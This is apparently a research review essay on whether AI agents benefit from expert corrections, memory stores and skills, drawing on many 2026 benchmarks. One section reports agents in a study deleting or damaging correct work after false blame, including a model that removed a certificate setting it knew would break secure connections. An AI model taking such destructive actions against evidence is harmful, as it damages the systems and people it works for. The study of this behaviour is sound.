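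Corrections collected by one model also helped the other. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with the finished store that Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0% with its own corrections. Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with the store built by Mistral Large, compared with 24.8% without memory. The difference lay mainly in how many useful rules each store held. On tasks that the model using the store had never solved alone but the other model had, about 31% of attempts succeeded, whichever model had built the store, although one of these two figures is based on only seven tasks. A company that changes its model could therefore keep some of the value of its past corrections.

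Gains from real experts would probably be smaller. The corrections came from an answer key, without errors or delays. They contained the whole sequence of actions as well as the comparison, which is far more than 11 bits, so the experiment can't show which part the agent needed. The researchers ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, though they have released their data and test software.

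### Learning or looking up the answer?

The agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so the store may simply have cached the answers. This is a serious objection because, after a failure, the agent had to copy the correct actions from the answer key word for word, replacing only details such as the customer's name. The software rejected any rule that left out a critical value.

Tablan and colleagues reply that each lesson describes a situation the agent has to recognise in a new conversation, where the simulated customer may phrase things differently. The memory system never received the hidden description of the task. They also argue that cached answers would not have helped a different model, and that the rules occasionally misfired on similar-looking cases, as general rules can.

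The first point is fair, because recognising the situation takes some skill. The argument from the second model is weaker, since a written answer helps anyone who can match it to the right question. The misfires are also weak evidence, because a narrow answer attached to a vague description would misfire too.

The results from the first round support the objection. An agent that reached a task late in that round already had lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had been general, it should have done better than an agent without memory. But with memory, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks compared with 6 without it, and Sonnet 5 solved 26 compared with 22, differences small enough to be chance. The researchers say this is because the tasks are largely independent and each depends on its own rule.

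So the agent seems to have matched a new conversation to a case it had seen before, which is more than looking up an answer but less than learning a general lesson. This is useful in a bank where the same kinds of dispute come back every week, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test new kinds of task.

### Clues for an intern

*The Agent's First Day* reports the largest gain from human guidance. The agent plays an intern at a simulated company and must learn how things are done by reading documents and asking colleagues. On a subset of hard tasks, human-written clues raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.24 to 0.83, while several rounds of self-improvement added only 0.04. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent reached, not the share of tasks it completed.

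The researchers describe two of the tasks in detail. In one, the agent had to choose advertising channels that would reach the most people within a budget, using a map of where the target customers lived.

| Clue for the advertising task | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct population figures, which the agent should have read off the map | 0.62 |
| The advice to treat the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard method for getting the most value within a limit | 0.85 |
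| Both | 1.00 |

Giving the agent the population figures does part of its work for it. The advice about the method is closer to what an experienced colleague might say, and it helped more. It is encouraging that a single sentence of advice helped so much.

The other task was to plan a team event. GPT-4o scored 0.17 alone and 0.72 once it had the valid dates and all the necessary files. Further clues about which data to use, and then about the overall strategy, added nothing, because the agent still got the calculations wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from a clue that supplied part of the answer. A real supervisor might well give such a clue, but the higher score is then little evidence of what the agent has learned.

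GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably need these clues less. Across all the benchmark's hard tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 3% of the time without help, compared with 32% for Gemini 3 Flash, a later model. A current model may well recognise a knapsack problem without being told, but it couldn't guess an unwritten company rule, so clues about such rules should lose their value more slowly.

### Skills written by people and by agents

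*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills chosen by the people who contributed the tasks. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, it also tested skills that the agent had written itself before a fresh copy of it attempted the task.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
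|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some of the most useful skills contained a professional convention that the agents didn't apply on their own. One task was to identify flood risks from river data. Without a skill, agents made up their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and showed how to fit it, and success rose to 68.5%. Across the benchmark, skills added 28.8 points in the natural sciences but 11.6 in software engineering, where the models had presumably seen more of the relevant procedures in training.

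However, the self-written skills are a poor test of self-improvement. The agent had to write them without solving the task, so it had no failures to learn from. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened its skills afterwards. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task.

In some of the self-written skills, the agent also stated errors as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, it wrote that the measurements were definitely in millimetres, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the verifier to also accept answers based on millimetres, so this example is less clear than it looks.

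The gain of 16.6 points from curated skills is probably at the high end of what a company could expect. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The benchmark also certifies only the task instructions as human-written. Contributors took the skills from public collections or their own experience, and a model may have helped write some of them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark that has so far published only its design, points out that most tests give an agent the right skill and an empty memory. An agent at work has to choose from whatever skills are installed and often carries notes from earlier tasks.

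*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of generating skills on 20 tasks, each with several variants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted every task. It succeeded 10.2% of the time without skills, 74.5% with skills written by people, and between 27% and 31% on average with each of the four generation methods.

This gap, too, partly results from how the researchers chose their tasks. An agent had to fail each variant at least half the time without a skill and solve it at least once with the human-written skill, but it didn't have to solve it with a generated one. The result also isn't independent of *SkillsBench*, because 17 of the 20 tasks are adapted from it. The scores can't be compared directly, since Zhong and colleagues altered the tasks. Tan and colleagues add that some *SkillsBench* tasks and skills have also changed between versions.

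One of the four methods resembles expert correction. After a failed attempt, the agent could question a simulated teacher, which had access to the human-written skills and gave directions without revealing the solution. Skills revised this way succeeded 27.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.1% for skills the agent revised by itself. The teacher-guided skills covered only about 40% of the task's key points, while the human-written skills covered 93%. Most of the information available to the teacher therefore never reached the agent's skills. The agent could also ask only about gaps it had noticed, whereas a supervisor who reads the failed run can point out others.

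On office tasks such as filling in court forms, Zhong and colleagues let both methods, teacher correction and self-revision, continue for four rounds. The success rate kept rising with the teacher, but with self-revision alone it rose once and then fell sharply as the agent rearranged its instructions without learning anything new. This follow-up covered three tasks and one model writing the skills, so its results are only suggestive.

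The gap between human and automatic writing is narrower in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, where Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared skills that evolved from an agent's own runs with human-written skills of 17 to 85 words. Trace2Skill started from the human version but failed to improve on it in validation on five of seven benchmarks. SkillOpt, which Yang and colleagues found so effective with GPT-5.5, scored 10 to 15 points below the human version on three question-answering benchmarks.

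But little of this advantage came from expertise. One of the human-written skills was an 18-word instruction to answer from the given text as briefly as possible. It added 66.2 points for a small Qwen model, mainly because the scoring rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. Once the agent's software enforced the answer format and reported violations, the same instruction added 2.2 points. Most of the evolved skills also came from a small model, with 9 billion parameters. When GPT-5.6 Sol built them instead, Trace2Skill beat the human-written skill by 5.4 points on a benchmark of company procedures, although SkillOpt got worse there.

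Jin and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent lacks a fact. On short factual questions, the small Qwen model answered 5.0% correctly without a skill and 6.3% with a skill built from facts in its own training questions. They also tested a short human-written skill with the instruction to request any fact the model couldn't recall. This cut wrong answers from 263 to 45 out of 300, but the model answered only 2.0% correctly because it received no replies to its requests. When the software replied with passages from the cited sources, accuracy rose to 60.0%.

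Missing facts like these, or the bank's ticket rule, have to come from outside the agent's own runs, but a person doesn't have to supply them. If the rule is in a manual, searching for it may take much less effort than having a supervisor explain it. The expert matters most when no document contains the rule, or when the agent has the document but still can't tell that the rule applies.

### From written guidance to corrections

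This evidence about skills is only indirect evidence about corrections. Contributors to *SkillsBench* set out to describe a whole procedure for a type of task, and had time to add scripts and check the details. A supervisor who corrects a failed run may have only a few minutes and supply one step or one rule. A person or program then has to turn that correction into an instruction for later tasks, and the experiment with the simulated teacher suggests that a lot can be lost in doing so. The gains from skills could therefore be much larger than the gains from a few corrections.

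The comparisons could also understate what an expert's correction adds. The author of a skill has to guess what the agent will get wrong. Clerks who have always opened a ticket before issuing a refund may not think to mention it, and might notice the omission only when they see the agent skip that step. Reading a failure could bring out knowledge that experts wouldn't include in a general guide. Most of the skills in these studies came from people who had not seen the agent fail, so the comparisons can't measure how much seeing the failure helps.

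The clues in *The Agent's First Day* are closer to corrections because they addressed particular weaknesses in the agent's work. But they helped with the task at hand, and the agent didn't have to retain any lessons for later. *Learning on the Job* required the agent to retain its lessons, but no human was involved. Alakuijala and colleagues used human corrections, but not from office specialists.

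A direct test would have practising professionals correct a set of failed runs. Some agents would learn from the runs with these corrections, others from the same runs with only verdicts, and others from the same runs with skills that the same professionals wrote in the same number of hours. All the agents would then attempt tasks that none of them had seen. The hours matter because the professionals could spend the same time on either corrections or skills. At the earlier rate of half an hour per failure, an accountant could spend a morning marking the errors in about eight runs or writing one skill. The experiments so far don't show which would help the agent more.

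## Does correcting one task help the agent with the next?

After the supervisor's correction, the bank's agent can reverse the early refund, open a ticket and close the $84 case properly. But the evidence so far gives some reason to doubt that the record of that case will help with the next customer. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents that repaired their own failures rarely got better at new tasks. In the study by Tablan and colleagues, the corrected banking agent did little better on new tasks than an agent without memory.

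Testing whether a correction helps with the next task takes two comparisons. Suppose the agent reads the record of the $84 case before it helps the next customer. The first comparison is between its performance with the corrected record and with the uncorrected one, which shows what the correction added. But the uncorrected record can mislead the agent, since it shows a refund without a ticket followed by a confident report that the job is done. The agent might do better with the corrected record only because that record doesn't mislead it. The second comparison is therefore with an agent that reads no record.

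### A failed record, a corrected record and a fresh start

Zhang and Lin made both comparisons in *After the Fix*. They formed 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox's insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting. The two tasks in each ThinkingBox pair came from the same family of workflows, and those in each APEX-Agents pair came from the same simulated workplace.

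In every pair, the agent (a DeepSeek Flash model) had failed the first task. One version of the record stopped at that failure, while the other continued through feedback and repair until the result was accepted. This took one round for 78 of the 100 ThinkingBox tasks. The feedback came from simulated users on ThinkingBox and from a model that reviewed the work against the marking criteria on APEX, so none of it came from humans.

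The agent then attempted the second task once under each of eleven conditions. Zhang and Lin ran the APEX pairs in two settings, one in which the agent received only text and one in which it also inherited the files it had changed during the first task. There were 3,300 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of second tasks accepted, with the result for the failed record before the slash and the result for the corrected record after it.

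| What the agent received from the first task | ThinkingBox | APEX, files and text | APEX, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh start) | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| The final state only | 37 / 36 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 47 |
| Full history of actions, results and feedback | 23 / 67 | 42 / 41 | 45 / 45 |
| Abstract skill: procedures, checks and lessons | 35 / 64 | 39 / 42 | 44 / 45 |
| Hybrid: an abstract or summary plus specific details | 28 / 60 | 41 / 45 | 48 / 40 |
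| Summary of the accepted result | – / 56 | – / 40 | – / 40 |
| Same summary plus the accepted actions | – / 67 | – / 44 | – / 52 |

On ThinkingBox, correcting the full history raised the agent's success rate from 23% to 67%. But the agent solved 42% of the tasks with no history, so deleting the failed history would have recovered 19 of those 44 percentage points. With the corrected history, the agent solved 46 tasks that it had failed with the uncorrected one. It had already solved 22 of those 46 with no history, so for these tasks the correction only undid the damage from the failed history.

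The 44-point difference is the relevant one if the bank's agent already reads its old runs. If the bank is still deciding whether to give its agent a memory, the relevant difference is the 25 points between the corrected history and a fresh start. That figure is less certain. The 100 pairs fall into only 15 groups of similar tasks, and when Zhang and Lin treated each group as a unit and adjusted for the number of comparisons, the advantage over a fresh start was no longer statistically significant.

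Neither APEX setting showed a comparable benefit. With text only, the corrected history gained ten tasks and lost ten compared with a fresh start. Chance could explain most of these differences, so they are weak evidence that corrections helped some tasks and harmed others. The fresh start was identical in both APEX settings, so it was effectively run twice, and its outcome still differed between runs on 17 of 100 tasks. On ThinkingBox, the corrected history gained 46 tasks and lost two, which is too lopsided for chance to explain.

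Even when the APEX tasks in a pair were similar, the corrected history gave the agent little or no help. Zhang and Lin judged that 42 of the pairs involved essentially the same kind of work, such as valuing a buyout under different assumptions about debt. Starting fresh, the agent solved 20 of these in each setting. With the corrected history, it solved 14 when it inherited the files and 21 when it received only text.

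### An obligation and a choice

Much of the gain on ThinkingBox seems to come from following a single rule: open a ticket, act, then close the ticket. The agent broke this rule in 55 of the 100 second tasks when given the failed history and in two when given the corrected history. Of the 54 tasks where the violation disappeared, 37 passed and 17 still failed for other reasons.

In the first task of one pair, a customer wanted to reinstate an insurance policy eight days after its cancellation, within the 30-day limit. In the second, the customer asked after 35 days, so the agent had to follow the same procedure but reject the request. It rejected the request in all the runs that Zhang and Lin inspected. But both when it started fresh and when it used a skill drawn from the failed run, it created a ticket that was already marked as solved, so the task failed. With the skill from the corrected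 run, it opened a ticket, rejected the request and closed the ticket.

On ThinkingBox, many tasks shared a rule that the agent kept breaking. Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks mostly shared no such rule, which helps explain why correcting one task helped so little with the others.

One APEX pair shows how a correction can do harm. Both tasks involved valuing a company by discounting, which converts future money into its value today. An analyst can assume that each year's money arrives at the end of the year or, under the mid-year convention, halfway through it. The choice changes the valuation because, at a 10% discount rate, the sixth year's money is divided by 1.1⁶ (about 1.77) under the first assumption and by 1.1⁵·⁵ (about 1.69) under the second.

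The second task explicitly required the mid-year convention, but the skill from the corrected first task described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated both versions and chose the full-year results, 40.45 and 44.83, over the correct mid-year figures, 41.62 and 46.22.

This was probably not luck. In both APEX settings, the agent passed the task from a fresh start and with all three forms of the uncorrected record (history, skill and hybrid), but failed with all three forms of the corrected record. The label "approved" may have led the agent to give the old convention too much weight, although Zhang and Lin did not test a version of the skill without the label.

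The ticket rule applies to every case of a certain kind, whatever the agent decides about the customer. The discounting convention was a choice, correct only because of what the first user wanted. The record of a corrected task contains both, and someone's acceptance of the result doesn't show which is which. At the bank, the supervisor may have let the agent refund the $84 before the shop replied to the complaint because the sum was so small. The record would show an open ticket and an early refund, both approved. If the next customer disputes $8,400, the agent should follow the ticket rule again but not refund the money before the shop replies.

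A simple order of priority can't settle this for every rule. In TellOnce, Zhou and colleagues give priority to current instructions, which is wrong for the ticket rule but would have been right in the discounting case. The agent needs to know which stored decisions a new request may override.

Corrections can also add a missing limit. In another APEX task, the agent should have analysed only one file, which had 2,500 rows. When given the hybrid record of the failed first task, it combined three files into 4,900 rows and got the wrong answer. With the corrected record, it used the right file, as it had when starting fresh.

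Zhang and Lin selected these cases after seeing the results, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show how often it matters. They propose a direct test in which the agent would receive the same corrected skill in three versions: unchanged, with a general reminder to check the new request, and with the conditions under which each rule applies. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether the conditions do more than make the agent cautious.

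*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that already stores such conditions. When an action fails, the system tries up to four small changes from the same starting point, without human involvement, and keeps a change only if an automatic test confirms an improvement. In the paper's example, a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly uses "age > 18". The stored correction is "age >= 18", with the condition that the request must include the boundary value. A later request for people strictly over 18 looks almost the same, but applying the correction would introduce an error. The system filters out records whose conditions don't fit, and a trained selector can then reject all the remaining ones.

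On tasks kept out of the learning stage, agents using this memory with an open model from OpenAI scored an average of 12.6 points higher across 12 benchmarks of mathematics, code and similar work. The gains shrank without the tests, and applying tested corrections to unsuitable decisions could lower scores instead. This supports storing the conditions under which a correction applies, although the selector, which was part of the same system, may also have contributed. It is also harder to check whether an insurance customer counts as "unpaid" than whether a query should include the number 18.

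A lesson can be useful only within the job it came from. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a skill for handling PDF files, refined on tasks from one professional role, raised scores in that role by 6.2 or 11.7 points, depending on the role. Using the skill for a different role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. This is only one skill, but a company that shares a correction between departments should probably test it in each.

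### Corrections that go out of date

An obligation can expire too. Suppose the bank first requires a ticket for every disputed refund, then only for those above $50, and later has its software open the tickets automatically. If every correction stays in the memory store, the agent will find three rules about tickets, each correct when a supervisor wrote it.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of leaving an outdated fact alongside its replacement. They gave two models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When the set contained the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 87.8% for a newer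 one with 14 billion. Every wrong answer repeated the outdated fact.

Both models are small, and the test was unusually hard because the updates were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training. One update, for example, gave Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model that returned to the old answer may have been relying on general knowledge, which a bank's internal rules would rarely contradict.

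*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) studied outdated rules in a setting closer to the bank's. A coding agent read a company's documents and internal chats, built a customer-support agent from them, and then updated it five times as policies changed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran every support agent and played the customers, and automatic checks decided whether each support case ended correctly. The outdated rules were old company policies rather than old corrections, but an agent that reads a memory store faces much the same problem.

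In the larger environment, an airline with more than 10,000 documents, agents that held every rule they needed still resolved only about six in ten cases. Their success rate fell from about seven in ten to about one in three once they had accumulated six or more outdated versions of rules. Having only a few did less harm, and in one case about a hotel refund, agents with three or four old versions of the rule succeeded in all 14 attempts. Overall, missing a rule was worse than having an extra outdated one.

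The researchers did not add old versions to otherwise identical agents, so the fall from seven in ten may have other causes as well. For example, rules that change often may be harder to apply. The researchers also recorded which versions an agent held, but not which one it used.

Rewriting the rules at each update helped agents handle changed rules. Agents that worked from the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on cases with a changed rule than on cases with a new one. The difference was only 3 to 7 points for agents that used rewritten notes, prompts or a graph of linked facts, because rewriting replaced the old rule instead of keeping it alongside the new one.

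Marking a rule as retired may not be enough. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers deleted the sentence that said which team handles exports of audit logs. The agent should then have left the field alone or passed the case to a person. The agents built by six of the seven coding models failed every one of these cases by assigning the work to a team named only in an old note marked as no longer applicable. This is a reason for the bank to move retired corrections to an archive that the agent can't search.

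Sometimes a rule lapses without anyone saying so. *STALE*, a benchmark by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), tests this with personal assistants. A user mentions cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best model tested gave the right response 55.2% of the time. The tests included models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer ones may do better. At the bank, the same thing would happen if new accounting software could match refunds to customers without needing tickets. A supervisor could then tell from the recorded reason for the ticket rule that the rule had lapsed.

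### How people revise skills in practice

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills for coding agents that had been revised at least once, about 40% of the skills sampled. Of the revisions, 55% changed a rule or a procedure. In a hand-labelled sample of 120 individual changes, 18% corrected an error and 20% followed a change in the code or tools. Not all the revisers were human, since about 38% of the changes carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot. Revision left 60% of the skills longer and 24% shorter.

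The researchers then tested the revisions' effects, using rules that named a specific command, file or identifier. Across 16 open models, adding such a rule raised compliance with it by 41 percentage points in single answers. Deleting one lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points in the eight models used for that test.

These rules also caused little harm outside their scope. On requests that didn't need the new rule, six models used the command or file in that rule only 2 to 6 points more often. That is reassuring, but it is easier to recognize when a request calls for a particular command than when the discounting convention applies.

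In a test where four agents carried out complete tasks, adding a rule raised the rate at which they took the required action by 23 percentage points. Every task in that test needed the rule, but the researchers estimate that only about 25% of later changes to the relevant files in the projects' actual histories needed it (plausible range 14% to 40%). The average gain across all work in the rule's area would therefore be about 0.25 × 23, or 6 points. Similarly, a correction about disputed charges helps most at a bank that handles many of them.

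### What form to keep

In *After the Fix*, the corrected full history scored 67% on ThinkingBox and the corrected abstract skill scored 64%, which is too close to rank them. Correction improved the full history by 44 points and the abstract skill by 29, but 12 of the 15 points between those improvements arose because the uncorrected history was so harmful. The larger improvement is therefore little reason to give the agent the corrected history over the corrected skill.

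The evidence is stronger for keeping the accepted actions along with a summary of the result. Adding the actions raised success by 11 points on ThinkingBox and by 4 and 12 points in the two APEX settings. The 12-point gain has the strongest statistical support, but it is no longer significant after adjusting for all 24 of the study's main comparisons. Even with that gain, the agent scored only 5 points higher than with a fresh start. The actions probably help because they show how to carry out a requirement that the summary only names, as with the ticket field that the agent left empty despite a written instruction.

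Adding the earlier failures and feedback to the accepted actions did not raise the ThinkingBox score further; it was 67% either way. The shorter record, with only the accepted actions, reduced the text the agent read by 12% to 32%, depending on the setting. But the agent then called the model more often, about twice as often when it had inherited files on APEX, so a shorter record can leave the agent more work to redo.

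In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) found that the span of a skill also matters. Eleven models wrote skills from their own runs, without human correction, and used them on later tasks from three benchmarks of app, office and data work.

| Skill written from | As text | As code |
|---|---|---|
| A whole task | −1.2 points | −4.1 points |
| One part of a task | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

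The figures are changes in average success compared with the same agent without skills. A skill for a whole task includes details that the next task may not share, while many tasks have parts in common. The case for text over code is weaker. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, skills for parts of tasks worked better as code on two of the three benchmarks.

This result fits the ticket rule, which concerns one part of a case and applies to many other cases. It is harder to reconcile with the success of full histories on ThinkingBox, but there the researchers gave the agent one corrected run from the same family of workflows, whereas Feng and colleagues had their agents retrieve the five closest skills from a mixed collection. Keeping whole cases may work for a bank whose disputes all follow the same steps. If its agent handles many kinds of work, a short rule for the step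 that went wrong seems safer, with a link to the original run for anyone who has to revise the rule.

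## What happens when the expert is wrong?

A link from a rule to its original run is also useful because the supervisor who wrote the rule may have been wrong. Experts can make at least five kinds of mistake. The obvious check, giving the agent the correction and repeating the failed task, would miss most of them.

| The expert's mistake | In the refund case | Result when the agent repeats the $84 case |
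|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | "Open a ticket first, but only for refunds above $50." The bank has no such limit. | Passes |
| A wrong diagnosis | "Create the ticket before you try to close it." | Fails, because the refund still comes before the ticket |
| A fix that works for another reason | "Email the disputes team before you refund." The team's inbox happens to open a ticket for every email. | Passes |
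| A rule that is too broad | "Open a ticket before paying any money into an account." | Passes |
| A correction of something that was right | Alongside the ticket rule: "Never search by account number." The bank allows both kinds of search. | Passes, thanks to the ticket rule |

Only the wrong diagnosis fails this check, and even then the agent might pass if it happens to open the ticket early. *TrajAudit* describes a similar check on coding agents. Without looking at the reference solution, annotators rewrote the step they had marked as decisive, and the agent continued from there. A success supports the claim that the step was on a causal path to the failure but, as the paper points out, does not prove that it was the only cause.

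### How often do experts pick the same step?

Wrong diagnoses are probably common, because people who study the same failed run often point to different steps. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the 184 failures in the Who&When dataset. The experts divided the runs among themselves, so there is no simple rate of agreement. They then discussed every label that its author had marked as uncertain until all three agreed. The finished dataset gives a single decisive step for each failure, so a label can look more certain than it was.

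*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured how well three annotators agreed before any discussion. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 on which agent in a group had caused the failure and 0.64 on which step had. For *TrajAudit*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on the earliest decisive step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step that they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that received any mark, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. From these figures, if one expert marks a step, the chance that a particular colleague also marked it is a little under half.

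This probably overstates how often experts disagree about the main cause, because the annotators could mark as many steps as they liked and some may have been more cautious than others. Not every disagreement is a mistake, since one expert may expect the agent to search the web first while another would accept writing code. The annotators were also specialists in AI systems, whereas a claims handler would know the bank's procedures better but might find an agent's log harder to read.

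### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the supervisor tells the agent to open a ticket before paying any money into an account, and the bank stores this as an approved rule. At first, this only adds an unnecessary ticket whenever the bank reverses an overdraft fee. Then other agents that read the same store start opening tickets too. After a month, the bank's records contain hundreds of successful fee reversals with tickets. Software that looks for lessons in successful runs may detect the pattern and add a second rule requiring a ticket for every reversed fee. A reviewer would now find two rules and hundreds of cases that agree, although they all result from the supervisor's one careless instruction.

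An expert's name on a wrong rule makes the problem worse, because agents and reviewers have less reason to question the rule. A shared store also gives the mistake more ways to spread. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a store that coding agents use in selected teams at the software company SAP. In July 2026 it held 1,144 memories with 7,863 links between them. An agent that retrieves one memory can follow its links to related knowledge, but it can reach a wrong memory just as easily.

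### How often must the expert be right?

Let p be the share of rules that are right. On tasks where the agent uses a rule, a right one raises its chance of success by g and a wrong one lowers it by h. The average change per use is

p·g − (1 − p)·h

This is positive only if

p > h / (g + h)

Suppose a right rule raises the chance of success by g = 0.2 and a wrong rule lowers it by h = 0.4. The bank then breaks even when 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of its rules are right. With 60% right, it loses 4 successes per 100 uses. With 70% right it gains 2, and with 90% right it gains 14.

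These values are only illustrative, but h is likely to be larger than g for a capable agent, because an agent that already succeeds in 80% of cases can gain at most 0.2 from a right rule and lose up to 0.8 from a wrong one. In the extreme case, a right rule guarantees success and a wrong one guarantees failure. If the agent's success rate is b, then g is 1 − b and h is b, so the break-even point is b. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need experts who are right more than 90% of the time. Here b is the success rate on the tasks where the rule applies. If the agent always gets disputed refunds wrong, a bad rule about them can't lower its success rate.

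The formula assumes that the agent uses right and wrong rules equally often, but a wrong rule that is too broad is used more often because it applies to more cases. If the agent uses each wrong rule twice as often as each right one, h counts double and the break-even point rises to 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8), or 80%.

Even a fairly weak check can make proposed rules worth adopting. Suppose that 60 of every 100 rules are right, and a check removes half of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. That leaves 60 right rules and 20 wrong ones, so 75% are right, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

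### Do agents resist a false correction?

The agent could act as a check on the expert by questioning corrections that the evidence doesn't support. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each task, the agent either completed a piece of work correctly or took over work that was already correct, and was then told, falsely, that the work had caused a problem. The agent could find records that supported the work, but the evidence that would settle the question was on systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

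In one task, a senior colleague blames a website's certificate setting for a fault. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would disable the site's secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and deleted the setting anyway, while three other models kept it and asked for the certificate provider to check.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model damaged correct work, it had nearly always accepted the blame first. In 59% of its damaging runs, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 made the harmful change even though it had already cited evidence for its decision.

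Two of the conditions that increased the damage would often accompany an expert's correction. Claims from someone in authority did more harm than any other kind of pressure in the study, including urgency. When a false claim appeared in the project's own context, such as a file of standing instructions, the agent accepted it and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs. A wrong rule in a memory store would reach the agent in much the same way.

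Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together had damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. The rate fell to 13.2% with a written rule that required new, checkable evidence before the agent undid verified work. It fell to 11.9% with software that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action, and to 10.8% when these actions were blocked only if the recent transcript showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence.

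The safeguards might be less attractive where most corrections are right. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all feedback would have done no damage. A supervisor who knows what the auditors want often can't put the proof in the agent's workspace, so a strict evidence rule would block valid corrections too. A second confirmation doesn't help much either if it comes from the same mistaken supervisor.

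Whether a model challenges a claim also depends on where the claim appears. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models more often named and rejected a wrong claim when it appeared under an outside role than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. SPROUT, the training method that rewrites guidance as one of the agent's own steps, might therefore make a wrong correction harder for the agent to catch during the run. Presenting the correction as someone else's would not fully solve this, because *The Self-Correction Illusion* also warns that a single sentence encouraging trust can override the safety this provides.

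There is even less evidence about training on corrections from unreliable experts. Ouyang and colleagues found that their agent coped well with simulated judges who were right only 70% of the time, but those judges gave only verdicts, not rules, and a confident wrong rule may do more harm than a wrong verdict. Lyu and colleagues filtered out many of an expert model's mistakes before training, but didn't test human mistakes. In the study of false accusations, a Claude model wrote the claims and people reviewed them. None of these experiments measured how a professional's mistake in correcting an agent affected later tasks.

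### Plausible guidance that does harm

Guidance can also do harm when it is sound for the tasks its author had in mind. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, changing only which skill it was given, if any. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed a task with one skill but passed it with a similar skill or none. The agent applied a skill to the wrong kind of task in only two of these cases. In 82, the skill was on topic but led the agent to get a task requirement wrong or leave it out.

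In one of these failures, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, it left the result as a plain ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. In another, a skill's example showed how to make several settings adjustable, but not the choice of model. The agent copied the example and omitted the model setting, which the task explicitly required. A correction with one worked example could mislead an agent in the same way.

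Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used more text and time, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The most common main cause was excessive testing and checking, which accounted for 67 cases. Experts often respond to a failure by adding a check, so many individually sensible corrections could together make an agent slow and expensive.

These numbers don't show how often skills do harm, because the researchers searched for harmful cases. In 87 of the 125 failures, they compared the skill with another skill, so the agent might also have failed with no skill at all. They also compared single runs, so luck may explain some of the failures, although they checked each case by hand and removed the doubtful ones.

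The skills in *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what an expert would write. The benchmark contains 107 tasks from operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like routes, staffing and production. Specialists wrote nine skills by hand, and the researchers ran GPT-5.4 with and without them. With the skills, the agent passed 8 tasks it had failed without them, but failed 12 it had passed.

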